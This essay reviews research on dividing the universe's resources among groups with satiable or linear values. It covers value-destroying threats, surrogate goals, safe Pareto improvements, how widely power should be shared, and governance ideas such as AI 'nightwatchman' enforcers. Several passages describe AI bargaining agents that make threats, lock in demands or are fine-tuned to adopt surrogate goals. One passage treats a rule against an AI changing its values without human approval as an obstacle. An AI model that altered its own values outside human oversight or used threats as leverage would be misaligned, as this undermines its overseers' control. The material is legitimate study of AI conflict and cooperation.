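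Early agreements could preserve the influence of satiable values by fixing shares before people become rich enough for their linear wants to dominate. MacAskill adds that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a common procedure now than once they do. But if the agreement allows people to resell their shares, linear buyers could still acquire most of the galaxies.

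Some people with linear views might act as if their views were concave. MacAskill considers a utilitarian who tries to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. They would try the most promising method first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. Returns could also diminish for someone looking for trading partners among distant civilisations, who would start with the most valuable ones. But if infinite value were achievable, the utilitarian might still want as much of it as possible, and so have a use for every galaxy.

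Many people will probably keep satiable values because they resist reflection and are attached to human identity. That doesn't make them likely to keep most of the stock, since people who are content with little have a reason to sell.

### One altruist in N

If the correct moral view is linear, its share of the distant galaxies depends on how many others are competing for them. Writing for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, those people will make up about 10 in N of everyone with approximately linear preferences of any kind. They reason that few people now care about resources on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists.

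If every altruist has linear preferences, the guess implies that one person in ten does. The rule can't hold when N is below 10, because altruists would then make up more than 100 per cent of the group. Altruists also disagree with one another, so the table's last column is based on the assumption that a tenth of them hold the correct view.

| Altruists among everyone | Altruists among people with linear preferences | People with the correct view among those with linear preferences |
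|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If everyone has the same wealth and satiable people sell all their distant galaxies, the last column also gives the correct view's share of nearly the whole stock. In each row, that share is ten times what the view's holders would get from an equal split among everyone.

*The value of moral diversity* allows for a better result. Forethought very roughly estimates that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people would come to hold the correct view and devote most of their resources to it. It considers it plausible that rivals with incompatible linear values are about as common, since they too must care about distant galaxies. The correct view would get half of those galaxies if the two groups were equally common, and 0.1 per cent if rivals were a thousand times as common.

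The tenfold advantage in Moorhouse and MacAskill's guess depends on nine people in ten lacking linear preferences. If great wealth leaves nearly everyone with linear preferences, altruists would be only about 1 in N of those competing for distant galaxies. Hardly anyone would sell territory cheaply, and the correct view's share would fall to roughly the proportion of people who hold it.

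## What if one group makes, or threatens to make, what another abhors?

Satiable people can sell their distant galaxies to people with linear values and lose nothing, but only if they don't mind what the buyers build there. Almost every calculation so far has counted other factions' territory as worth zero, but territory has negative value to a faction that abhors what its neighbour builds there.

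### A neighbour's tenth

Suppose a faction controls a tenth of the stock, and the value it gets rises with the logarithm of the number of star systems it controls. Its tenth gives it 95 per cent of the value it could get from the whole. Suppose also that other factions use some of the remaining territory to make something it finds terrible, such as minds that suffer constantly.

The table gives the faction's total value, good minus harm, on a scale where 1 is its best possible future and 0 is extinction. Bounded harm follows the saturating curve with k = 10¹¹ star systems and never exceeds 1. Linear harm grows in proportion to the territory, and its weight is the harm from the whole stock.

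| Share of the stock that makes the terrible thing | Bounded harm | Linear harm, weight 1 | Linear harm, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1% | −0.05 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −9.05 |
| 90% | −0.05 | 0.05 | −89.05 |

A limit on harm protects the faction from large amounts of evil but not from small ones. Evil made with a thousandth of the stock already does the maximum damage, leaving the faction slightly worse off than if everyone had died. The limit helps only if it is low. If the worst possible harm were 0.1, the faction would keep 0.85 whatever anyone else did. Linear harm is mild at first if its weight is 1, but at a weight of 100, the harm from a neighbour's tenth of the stock is more than nine times the faction's own good.

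These figures come from counting good and bad separately. A faction could instead subtract the bad from the good and apply the curve to what is left. If a tenth of the stock does good and a thousandth does harm that weighs the same per unit, the net amount is 9.9 per cent of the stock, and a logarithmic faction still gets 95 per cent of its possible value. If the harm weighs 100 times as much per unit, it cancels all the good and the total is zero.

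### The infernotopia argument

Forethought argues that a lower limit on value is very implausible. Its example is common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the Solar System support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or create a powerful new technology. The technology has probability p of ending civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts. Otherwise, it produces an infernotopia with ten times as many beings.

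If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the decision-maker should create the technology only if p is above 0.9. (Forethought writes "less than 0.1", which would be correct if p were the chance of the larger hell.) Many people who doubt that a utopia ten times as large is ten times as good will still find it plausible that a hell's badness grows in proportion to its size. However bad a hell is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

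If badness is unlimited but goodness has a low ceiling, even a tiny chance of a terrible future can make the expected value of human survival negative, which is alarming. Common-sense utopia needs only the Solar System and, on this view, is already near the ceiling. There are about 10²² accessible star systems. If an infernotopia using the same resources as the utopia is at least as bad as the utopia is good, turning all those systems into hells would be at least 10²² times as bad as the best possible future is good. If the chance of this is more than one in 10²², survival has negative expected value, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do.

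Under the same assumptions, a single star system of this kind in a divided universe would cancel the good in all the others. A 1 per cent chance of a hundred such systems would have the same effect on expected value.

Forethought presents this as a problem for bounded views, which their holders could answer in two ways. They could give up the ceiling on goodness, so that a paradise in one system can make up for a hell in another, but then they would no longer be satiable. Or they could accept a limit on badness and say that, beyond some point, another billion tortured people hardly matter. A faction that rejects both is satiable about good things but insatiable about preventing bad ones. It might be happy to live in one galaxy, but it shouldn't sell the others without conditions on their use and a way to inspect them.

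### Utopias that horrify each other

This problem can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose two linear factions each value the whole stock at 1 if they use it themselves and at −a if the other does. An equal division is worth (1 − a)/2 to each. If a is 0.5, each gets 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get if it were indifferent to how the other used its share. If a is more than 1, both would do better by agreeing to leave the galaxies unused than by dividing them equally.

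This also makes compromise more attractive. Suppose the factions could use the whole stock in some third way, worth h to each of them. If neither minded the other's plans, they should switch only if h is above 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.25 if a is 0.5, and to 0 if a is 1. Factions horrified by each other's utopias may therefore have more to gain from hybrid goods than factions that merely find each other's plans pointless.

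It is hard to say how common such conflicts would be. Nardo's critic, who raised the clash over wild nature, expects people's moral intuitions to diverge much further once they have the power to act on them. Nardo thinks such clashes are rare, but that is an observation about people today, few of whom have had the chance to carry any moral view to an extreme.

Forethought pictures moral reflection as a set of random walks from the same starting point. On average, the distance between any two walkers grows with the square root of time. But two views can be far apart without being opposed. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences may see almost no value in a galaxy of blissful minds that have no preferences. Forethought adds that, as each side optimises further, its ideal might start to get worse by the other side's standards, in which case the other side would assign it negative value.

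Harm is probably more often a by-product than an aim. Humans slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, mostly because they want cheap meat. In future, people might design digital servants that never complain, even if their servitude is bad. These conflicts are easier to settle, because those responsible don't value the harm itself. If better treatment for digital minds costs little, a minority that cares about it can pay the majority to provide it.

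### Harm as a bargaining tool

The possibility of such payments gives people a reason to threaten harm they would otherwise have no interest in causing. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Both sides of an ordinary moral trade think it makes the world better, but here Bob is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he pays.

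A value-destroying threat works by lowering the other side's disagreement point, which is what that side gets without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob have linear values and each own half the stock. Without threats, neither has a reason to give up territory. Now suppose Alice can spend 1 per cent of the stock on cruelty, and Bob weighs harm 30 times as heavily as good. If they fail to agree, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. The Nash solution now gives Alice 64.5 per cent of the stock and Bob 35.5 per cent.

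If Bob weighs harm 100 times as heavily, he gets −0.5 without a deal, and the Nash solution gives him only 0.5 per cent of the stock. In both cases Alice harms no animals, but Bob loses territory he would have used well by his own standards.

Forethought thinks that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to threats from others. One reason is that a threat works only if others believe you would carry it out, and someone who thinks suffering is bad wherever it happens would have to make the world worse by their own standards to do so. They are also easier to threaten than someone who cares only about their own garden, because the threatener could cause suffering in any galaxy and wouldn't need to reach a particular place.

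Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. Forethought worries less about this because Alice can usually get more leverage from the same resources by threatening a specific harm.

Two rational parties might still carry out threats that both would rather avoid. The technology that lets them enforce trades also makes their threats believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) researches conflict between powerful AI systems. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before they discover the conflict.

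### How much executed threats would ruin

Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If good and bad weigh equally, Forethought calculates that the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, one from the good those resources could have produced and one from the harm they do instead. If bad weighs 100 times as much as good, the future is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, even if people use the other 99 per cent perfectly.

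The next table gives Forethought's verdicts on whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future. The fourth column covers the case where people spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats, and the last covers the case where someone has found a way to prevent this.

| Is goodness bounded above? | How the view counts good and bad | Do bads weigh heavily? | Mostly-great future, with executed threats | Mostly-great future, without them |
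|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Jointly | No | Likely | Likely |
| Yes | Jointly | Yes | Unlikely | Likely |
| Yes | Separately | Either | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Likely |
| No | Either | No | Uncertain, and unlikely if rival linear views are incompatible | Unlikely through trade |
| No | Either | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely through trade |

With separate counting, good and bad each have their own tally. If both tallies have limits of equal size, a large civilisation will probably reach both, and the total will be about zero. If the limit on the bad tally is much larger, or there is no limit on it, the total will probably be negative.

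Preventing threats changes the conclusion for two of the five views. The linear views still fail, because their holders control only part of the stock and can rarely gain much by trading with one another.

The outlook in the last column is too optimistic for views that count good and bad separately, because it is based on the assumption that threats are the only important source of harm. Factions could also cause enormous suffering through neglect, or because they believe it is just. If a thousandth of the stock is enough to reach the limit on badness, careless treatment of digital servants could do as much damage as extortion. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. The same argument supports making sacrifices to prevent other kinds of cruelty.

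### Surrogate goals

One proposal for making threats harmless is to adopt an extra aim, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten that instead of what really matters. In Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the surrogate goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and the name to a blog post by Baumann.

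Suppose Bob hands his negotiations to an AI system that cares as much about preventing such spheres as about preventing cruelty. Alice can now threaten to make spheres instead of threatening cruelty. Bob's system gives in just as often as before, so she loses nothing by switching. But if it refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is useless platinum instead of suffering. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of resources are used to carry out threats and harm weighs 100 times as much as good, the value of the future would rise from −0.01 to 0.99.

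Bob could still lose most of his territory, because Alice's threats work as well as before. Baumann presents the method as a way to prevent the worst outcomes and suggests using it alongside other defences.

A surrogate goal is hard to design well. Alice will keep threatening animals if she doubts that Bob's system cares about spheres, or if spheres take more resources to make than cruelty does. If spheres take far fewer, Bob has made extortion easier. Alice may also threaten both at once to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests a surrogate with no limit on how bad it can get, such as a sphere that is worse the larger it is. Alice would then have a reason to threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding cruelty.

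Bob may also not know the downsides of each threat for Alice. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows more than the target about these downsides, which can include damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties. A surrogate that works with one threatener may fail with another. Choosing a surrogate is even harder when there are many potential victims. If a family all want Alice to spare the same person but adopt unrelated surrogates, she can pressure them all at once only by threatening that person.

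Experiments have now produced some evidence that AI systems can adopt surrogate goals. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. Each had an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and a threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

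Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where burning money had nothing to do with threats, it changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

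The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could only give in or refuse. A real target might respond to hostile advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The method also depends on threateners believing in the surrogate goal and switching to threatening it, which the experiment didn't test.

### Safe Pareto improvements

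Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties bargain and leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. For example, two sides on the brink of war could instead hold a lottery for the territory, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

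*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash, which is terrible for both. Before playing, they agree to choose symbolic tokens instead of actions, and to let the tokens determine what they actually do and what they pay each other.

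| Tokens chosen | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the relative sizes of gains and losses, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If the agreement only made crashes less bad, both would have more reason to dare. The extra value comes from an outcome that the players would never choose without compensation. The second player concedes completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. This total of 8 is larger than the 6 available in any of the original outcomes, and the first player can transfer some of it to the second.

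Such agreements don't always exist. To find out how often they do, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more common. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, which brought back part of the original bargaining problem.

Another version works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. The players always choose the outcome with the largest total, but divide it according to the tokens and promise any surplus to an outsider. The outsider pays a fixed price for this promise in advance, and the players share the money. If the whole accessible universe is being divided, there may be no outsider to buy the promise. Groups in separate disputes could swap their promises instead.

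DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether each side would choose to take part. In their model, the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiating program computes the default outcome and, if that outcome is wasteful, switches to one that is better for both players, provided the other program proposes the same change. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by using such a program. Each can also safely agree to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

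Suppose one AI system demands half of what is at stake and another demands 80 per cent. By default, the second would respond to the deadlock by setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they could still fight for control, but without the device. The proof assumes the programs can read each other's code exactly, which rival factions might not allow. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify afterwards.

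Another gap, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that a faction may start with a higher demand if it expects a safe Pareto improvement to limit the harm from conflict. Others might then refuse to take part unless they were sure that the agreement hadn't led it to demand more. Surrogate goals may also work only if factions adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer could accidentally rule them out, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed every human, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

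### Refusing to pay, and outlawing threats

Bob could instead commit never to give in. In the example where he weighs harm 30 times as heavily as good, Alice gains 14.5 per cent of the stock if her threat works and loses 1 per cent if she has to carry it out. The threat is worth making if she thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that Bob will give in. So to deter her, his commitment has to be almost completely convincing. If it isn't, or if Alice has already bound herself to act, she carries out the threat when Bob refuses, and the animals suffer.

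Baumann also warns that because refusal makes threateners worse off, they might punish people for adopting such a policy by harming what those people really care about. He still thinks refusal may prove useful, and suggests adopting a surrogate goal beforehand so that any punishment falls on that instead. Bob would also need to tell threats apart from offers. If he refuses to pay anyone who might otherwise cause harm, he loses the chance to help animals by paying people who simply want cheap meat.

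Laws against extortion face the same difficulty. Forethought notes that many legal systems punish blackmail and threats of violence, and let people escape contracts signed under duress. But none defines extortion in a way that rules out value-destroying threats, which suggests there may be no objective way to define it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that groups could change themselves so that they would produce what others consider bad unless they receive more resources. If Alice changed herself so that she really wanted cruel farms, a court might see her demand for payment as an ordinary price for giving up something she valued.

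It might be easier to ban the harm itself. A court that enforced a ban on torture would not need to know why anyone wanted to commit it, and most factions would lose little. But such a ban wouldn't cover harms that only some factions recognise, such as the destruction of wilderness or the creation of minds without preferences. Enforcement would also be difficult if star systems are as easy to defend as Forethought suspects. A faction that could deter attackers by credibly threatening to destroy its own territory could also use that threat for extortion.

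## How widely should power be spread, and what institutions would a settlement need?

Each extra person who controls part of the universe is another possible trading partner, and another person who might threaten the rest. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people should share power if the only aim is a near-best future. This assumes that the powerholders differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen people alive today.

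### A few buyers for the distant galaxies

The estimate starts from the auction described earlier, in which satiable "easygoers" leave the distant galaxies to people with linear values. Forethought assumes that the correct moral view is linear. It calls people who devote most of their resources to that view bodhisattvas, and people with incompatible linear values rivals. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals are equally rich on average, the future achieves this fraction of the value possible:

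B / (B + R).

One bodhisattva and three rivals would achieve 25 per cent, whether there were a hundred easygoers or a billion.

Suppose each powerholder has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and a chance q of being a rival. If there is at least one person of either kind, the bodhisattvas' expected share of the distant galaxies is p/(p + q). If there is nobody of either kind, the future is worth nothing in this model. With N powerholders, the expected value is therefore

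p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

Only the part in square brackets depends on N. It is the chance that somebody wants the distant galaxies at all.

The table uses Forethought's example, where p and q are both 1 in 10,000. The last column also assumes that one person in a million is a destroyer, someone who would ruin everything if they could.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
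|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

Up to about 1,000 powerholders, expected value grows almost in proportion to their number, because each additional person is another chance of including a bodhisattva. Beyond 100,000, the group almost certainly includes one already. Adding people then increases the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportion, which makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

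Forethought's estimates for p range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. Given that range, it expects each tenfold increase in powerholders to add about the same amount of value until there are 100,000 to a million of them. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, value stops rising sooner and at a lower level. With rivals at 1 in 100 and bodhisattvas still at 1 in 10,000, a few hundred powerholders are enough to bring value close to its maximum of about 1 per cent.

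Destroyers matter only if one person could do enormous damage alone, which Forethought thinks is somewhat unlikely. One possible method is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be destroyers, which it calls a wild guess, and concludes that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. With the table's values of p and q, the best number rises only from about 5,500 to 50,000 as the rate of destroyers falls across that range. But if all 8 billion people held power, even the lowest rate would mean about 80 destroyers, and the universe would have almost no chance of surviving.

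That is a better argument for stopping anyone from destroying the universe than for keeping most people out of power. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that a lone destroyer could succeed, then at the table's rates, giving power to all 8 billion people instead of the best number lowers the expected value only from about 50 to 45 per cent.

### Argument, shared projects and like-minded elites

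In Forethought's analysis, larger groups can also fund moral public goods that each member values only slightly. Forethought guesses that people value such a good somewhere between a millionth as much as their own projects and just as much, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, if everyone can coordinate, ten powerholders would have a one in six chance of being able to fund the good, a thousand would have an even chance, and a million would almost certainly be able to.

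Powerholders may also think better if they have to argue with equals. A dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on the dictator's favour. Forethought expects most of the improvement to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one. Having up to about 10,000 might help further, because one of them may hold a rare view with an insight the others would accept. In a group that large, someone is also likely to be willing to have AI systems make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones.

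All these figures depend on guesses, and Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is higher than its models suggest. The models leave out fairness and the possibility that people who seize power illegally are worse than average. They also assume that powerholders are as varied as humanity, which is least plausible for a small group that has carried out a coup together. If 10,000 powerholders consisted of 100 groups of 100, and everyone within each group thought alike, they would be equivalent to only 100 independent people, which lowers the expected value in the table from 43 to 1 per cent.

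Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is especially important compared with preventing milder concentrations of power, such as growing wealth inequality. In the model without destroyers, reducing the number of powerholders from 8 billion to a million loses no value, while reducing it from a million to ten loses nearly all of it. The model doesn't account for what the people who lose power are owed, so the first result doesn't justify disenfranchising 99.99 per cent of humanity.

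### If the correct view is satiable

Forethought thinks diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for moral diversity. A satiable view doesn't have to outnumber its rivals, since one person who holds it can achieve nearly all its value with a modest territory. If each of N powerholders has a probability p of holding the view, the expected share of its value achieved is roughly the chance that at least one of them holds it, 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is 63 per cent with 10,000 powerholders and almost 100 per cent with 100,000. These figures hold even if rivals are a thousand times as common, whereas a linear view that badly outnumbered could get only 0.1 per cent of its possible value.

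A satiable view might also be far more popular. If half of all people would build something like common-sense utopia, ten independent powerholders would give a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

Harm could reverse this conclusion. On some satiable views, suffering in a thousandth of the stock could cancel all the good elsewhere. Anyone who ruled a territory cruelly would then count as a destroyer. Cruel or careless rulers are probably far more common than people who want to end the universe. Such a view favours giving many people territory, but only with strict limits on what they may do there.

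### Property and auctions

The auction model assumes that someone can hold an auction and enforce the results. Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask more generally in *Liberalism Forever* whether markets and democratic government would still work in a future with advanced AI, explosive growth and large-scale space settlement. They review the standard arguments for each and conclude that most still hold, some in a stronger form.

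Goldstein and Salib favor markets partly because people often can't say what they want until they face real choices at real prices, so even a superintelligent planner might lack the information it needs. AI could also make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, and bargaining would then move resources to whoever would pay most for them, regardless of who owned them first. Goldstein and Salib are therefore less worried than MacAskill about a rule of "seizers keepers" in space. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They expect clear property rights in medium-sized bundles to work better than common ownership, which weakens the incentive to use resources well, or tiny holdings, which make large deals hard to assemble.

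The comparison with oil is weak if the first owner has linear values. Rockefeller wanted to sell his oil, and competitors could find more of it or invent substitutes. Someone who wants every galaxy for a single project has no reason to sell, and once every galaxy has an owner, there is no more matter to find. A market would spread these galaxies among more people only if their owner wanted something other people had.

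Goldstein and Salib reply that even linear factions can gain from trade through specialisation and invention. One civilisation might study propulsion while another studied how to turn matter into computers. They are right that such factions have something to exchange, but the gains vary greatly in size. A deal that saved a thousand years of travel would be worth only one part in 5 million of the galaxies. Better ways of using matter could multiply everyone's output many times over, but they wouldn't change a linear faction's value fraction, because the faction could use the same inventions if it controlled everything.

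*Liberalism Forever* also relies on the idea that welfare consists of people getting what they prefer, which is how the economic theorems it draws on define it. Goldstein and Salib therefore think a future could go well even if its inhabitants were selfish and never improved morally, though they accept that this is less secure if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure. Even a perfectly efficient market would satisfy preferences based on false beliefs, for example by building temples to a god who doesn't exist if believers bid the most.

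Some people object to allowing sales at all. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes giving everyone a share of space that they can never sell, lease or borrow against. It cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold most of them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. A ban on sales would have precedent, since the law already stops people from selling their organs or themselves.

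A complete ban on sales would protect sellers from mistakes, but it would leave linear views with far less than they could get by trading. In Forethought's example, bodhisattvas are 1 in 10,000 of the population. They would get 50 per cent of the galaxies at auction, but only 0.01 per cent if everyone had an equal share that they couldn't sell. A partial ban would reduce their share much less. If each of 8 billion people had a billion star systems that they could never sell, those reserves would take up only 0.08 per cent of 10²² systems. This wouldn't satisfy people who object to any permanent inequality, but it would prevent anyone from bargaining away everything they had.

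The essay also proposes allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and each further shell later, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds. The affectable universe would have about 16 million such shells. By Ord's figures, allocating one a year would lose well under 1 per cent of the galaxies. A commenter objects that people could clone themselves to claim extra shares in later rounds. The suggested remedy is to count a person's clones as one claimant.

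All of this may not matter if property rights don't survive. *On owning galaxies* argues that expecting to swap shares in an AI company for galaxies shows a lack of imagination about how much would change. A commenter agrees that property rights may not survive, but defends planning for the possibility that they do. AI systems with the wrong aims might leave people nothing, and systems devoted to the moral good might redistribute everything. But systems might also simply follow their developers' rules, which might preserve existing ownership.

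### Self-governing territories

A second option is to let each group govern its own territory. This protects a minority from majorities in other territories, but not from the majority in its own. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that this arrangement would be disastrous without a common enforcer, even if no territory could conquer another.

A reckless territory could still start vacuum decay. Damon Binder, whose estimate Forethought cites, gives a 25 per cent chance that it is possible to trigger deliberately. A cruel territory could create suffering on a vast scale behind strong defences. If each of the 20 billion galaxies had a one in a billion chance of going badly wrong, 20 would be expected to do so. Territories might also waste resources racing one another to unclaimed galaxies.

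Distance makes ordinary government useless against these dangers. Empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, but a message from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years. Trade would suffer too, because cheating would be hard to detect. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, uses his computers to run blissful experiences, which Andy values, and Andy, in Andromeda, runs copies of Earl in return. The two uses of a computer probably look the same from a distance. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep up his side of the deal for more than 2 million years before finding out.

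Forethought's solution is to put an AI enforcer on every probe, an idea it takes from a supplement to the AI 2040 scenario. This "nightwatchman" would retain overwhelming power over the colony its probe founded, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of it on board. It would enforce a short universal code against stealing territory, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Otherwise, the inhabitants would govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between galaxies and perhaps collect taxes.

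The enforcers would have to be extremely reliable. With one in each of 10²² star systems, each would need a less than 1 in 10²⁴ chance of failing to keep the expected number of failures below 0.01. If they all had the same design, a single flaw could affect every colony. Using many designs would avoid that, but would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. The code could also be wrong, and distant colonies would eventually move too far away to receive corrections. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers could do nothing beyond their narrow task.

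Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a pluralistic society would agree to an institution nobody could ever challenge, since elections and divided powers exist to prevent that. They also worry that delaying settlement for a long period of moral reflection would mean suppressing growth, because an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries. Forethought wants people to finalise the code before any dangerous probe leaves. A society could help reconcile these positions by continuing to grow within the Solar System while it debated the rules for leaving.

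### Votes and taxes

Democratic government is much better at funding shared goods. Goldstein and Salib explain this with a theory in which leaders care only about staying in power. A dictator who needs the support of a few generals can buy it with private gifts. A leader who needs the support of more than half the voters finds it cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as research and infrastructure. In the earlier example with a million galaxy owners, a candidate who promised to fund the shared good would win easily, because every voter would be a thousand times better off.

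People with great wealth may promise to share it when they fear a revolt, then break the promise once the danger passes. Giving others the vote makes the promise harder to break. Elections also let voters remove a bad government without knowing which policies would have been best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable as the future becomes less predictable, although a new government couldn't call back probes that had already left at close to the speed of light.

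The weakness of majority rule is that every vote counts the same, however much the voter cares. Suppose 99 voters mildly dislike the thought of distant galaxies full of digital minds, and each would drop the objection in return for one barren star system. The hundredth voter wants those minds more than anything and would give up a million systems for them. The majority would vote to ban the minds. Goldstein and Salib's argument about easy bargaining suggests that the minority could bargain for an exemption, but the majority could demand almost everything the minority owned, because nobody else could lift the ban.

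Digital voters would make majority rule even riskier, because anyone who could cheaply create AI systems with chosen opinions could win an election by buying enough computers. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying separate votes to AI systems that merely serve a particular human, capping the total AI vote, or limiting how fast AI systems may reproduce. They would put many such rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

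A common government with limited powers could combine taxation with protected territory. The next table compares it with the other three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can a majority ban what a minority values most? | Can people fund shared goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Property rights and auctions | No, as long as courts uphold the rights | Only through voluntary contracts, which often fail in large groups |
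| Self-governing territories | Only inside its own territory | Inside each territory, but not between them |
| Majority rule | Yes | Yes, if most voters want them |
| Common government with a tax and entrenched rights | Only by changing the constitution | Yes, up to the limit on the tax |

Capping the tax protects dissenters but gives up most of the possible gain. In the million-galaxy example, a tax that took everything would raise each owner's value from 1 to 1,000. A tax capped at 10 per cent would raise it to only about 101, with 0.9 from the owner's own projects and 100 from the shared good. But someone who cared nothing for the shared good would keep 0.9 instead of losing everything. A society unsure whether voters would choose well has good reason to accept this trade-off.

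Such a government also needs people willing to create it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a coalition of democratic countries, partly because it expects one to encourage moral reflection, compromise and trade. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

### Values that expand at any cost

A fair settlement could still fail if the groups that expanded fastest cared least about anything valuable. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of this worry, one of which could be solved by agreements.

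Suppose two linear factions each own half a galaxy and race for an unclaimed one. They can burn resources to speed up their probes, and each gets a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of everything burned. If each does what is best for itself given what the other does, each burns half of what it has and ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they agree to split the new galaxy evenly instead of racing, each ends up with a whole galaxy's worth. Both want that agreement, and better technology might help them keep it.

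Suppose one faction has what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, and wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It burns everything it has and has no interest in an agreement, because it wants to burn resources. The other faction's best option is to burn about a fifth of a galaxy, and it ends up with 0.59.

Carlsmith presents this as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with good values can copy their competitors' strategies and differ only in how they use what they gain. A total utilitarian could copy a faction that gathered matter for paperclips, but copying locusts would mean destroying the resources the utilitarian wanted to use. Groups might also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or steal, if they stop to reflect, or if they have fragile humans to protect.

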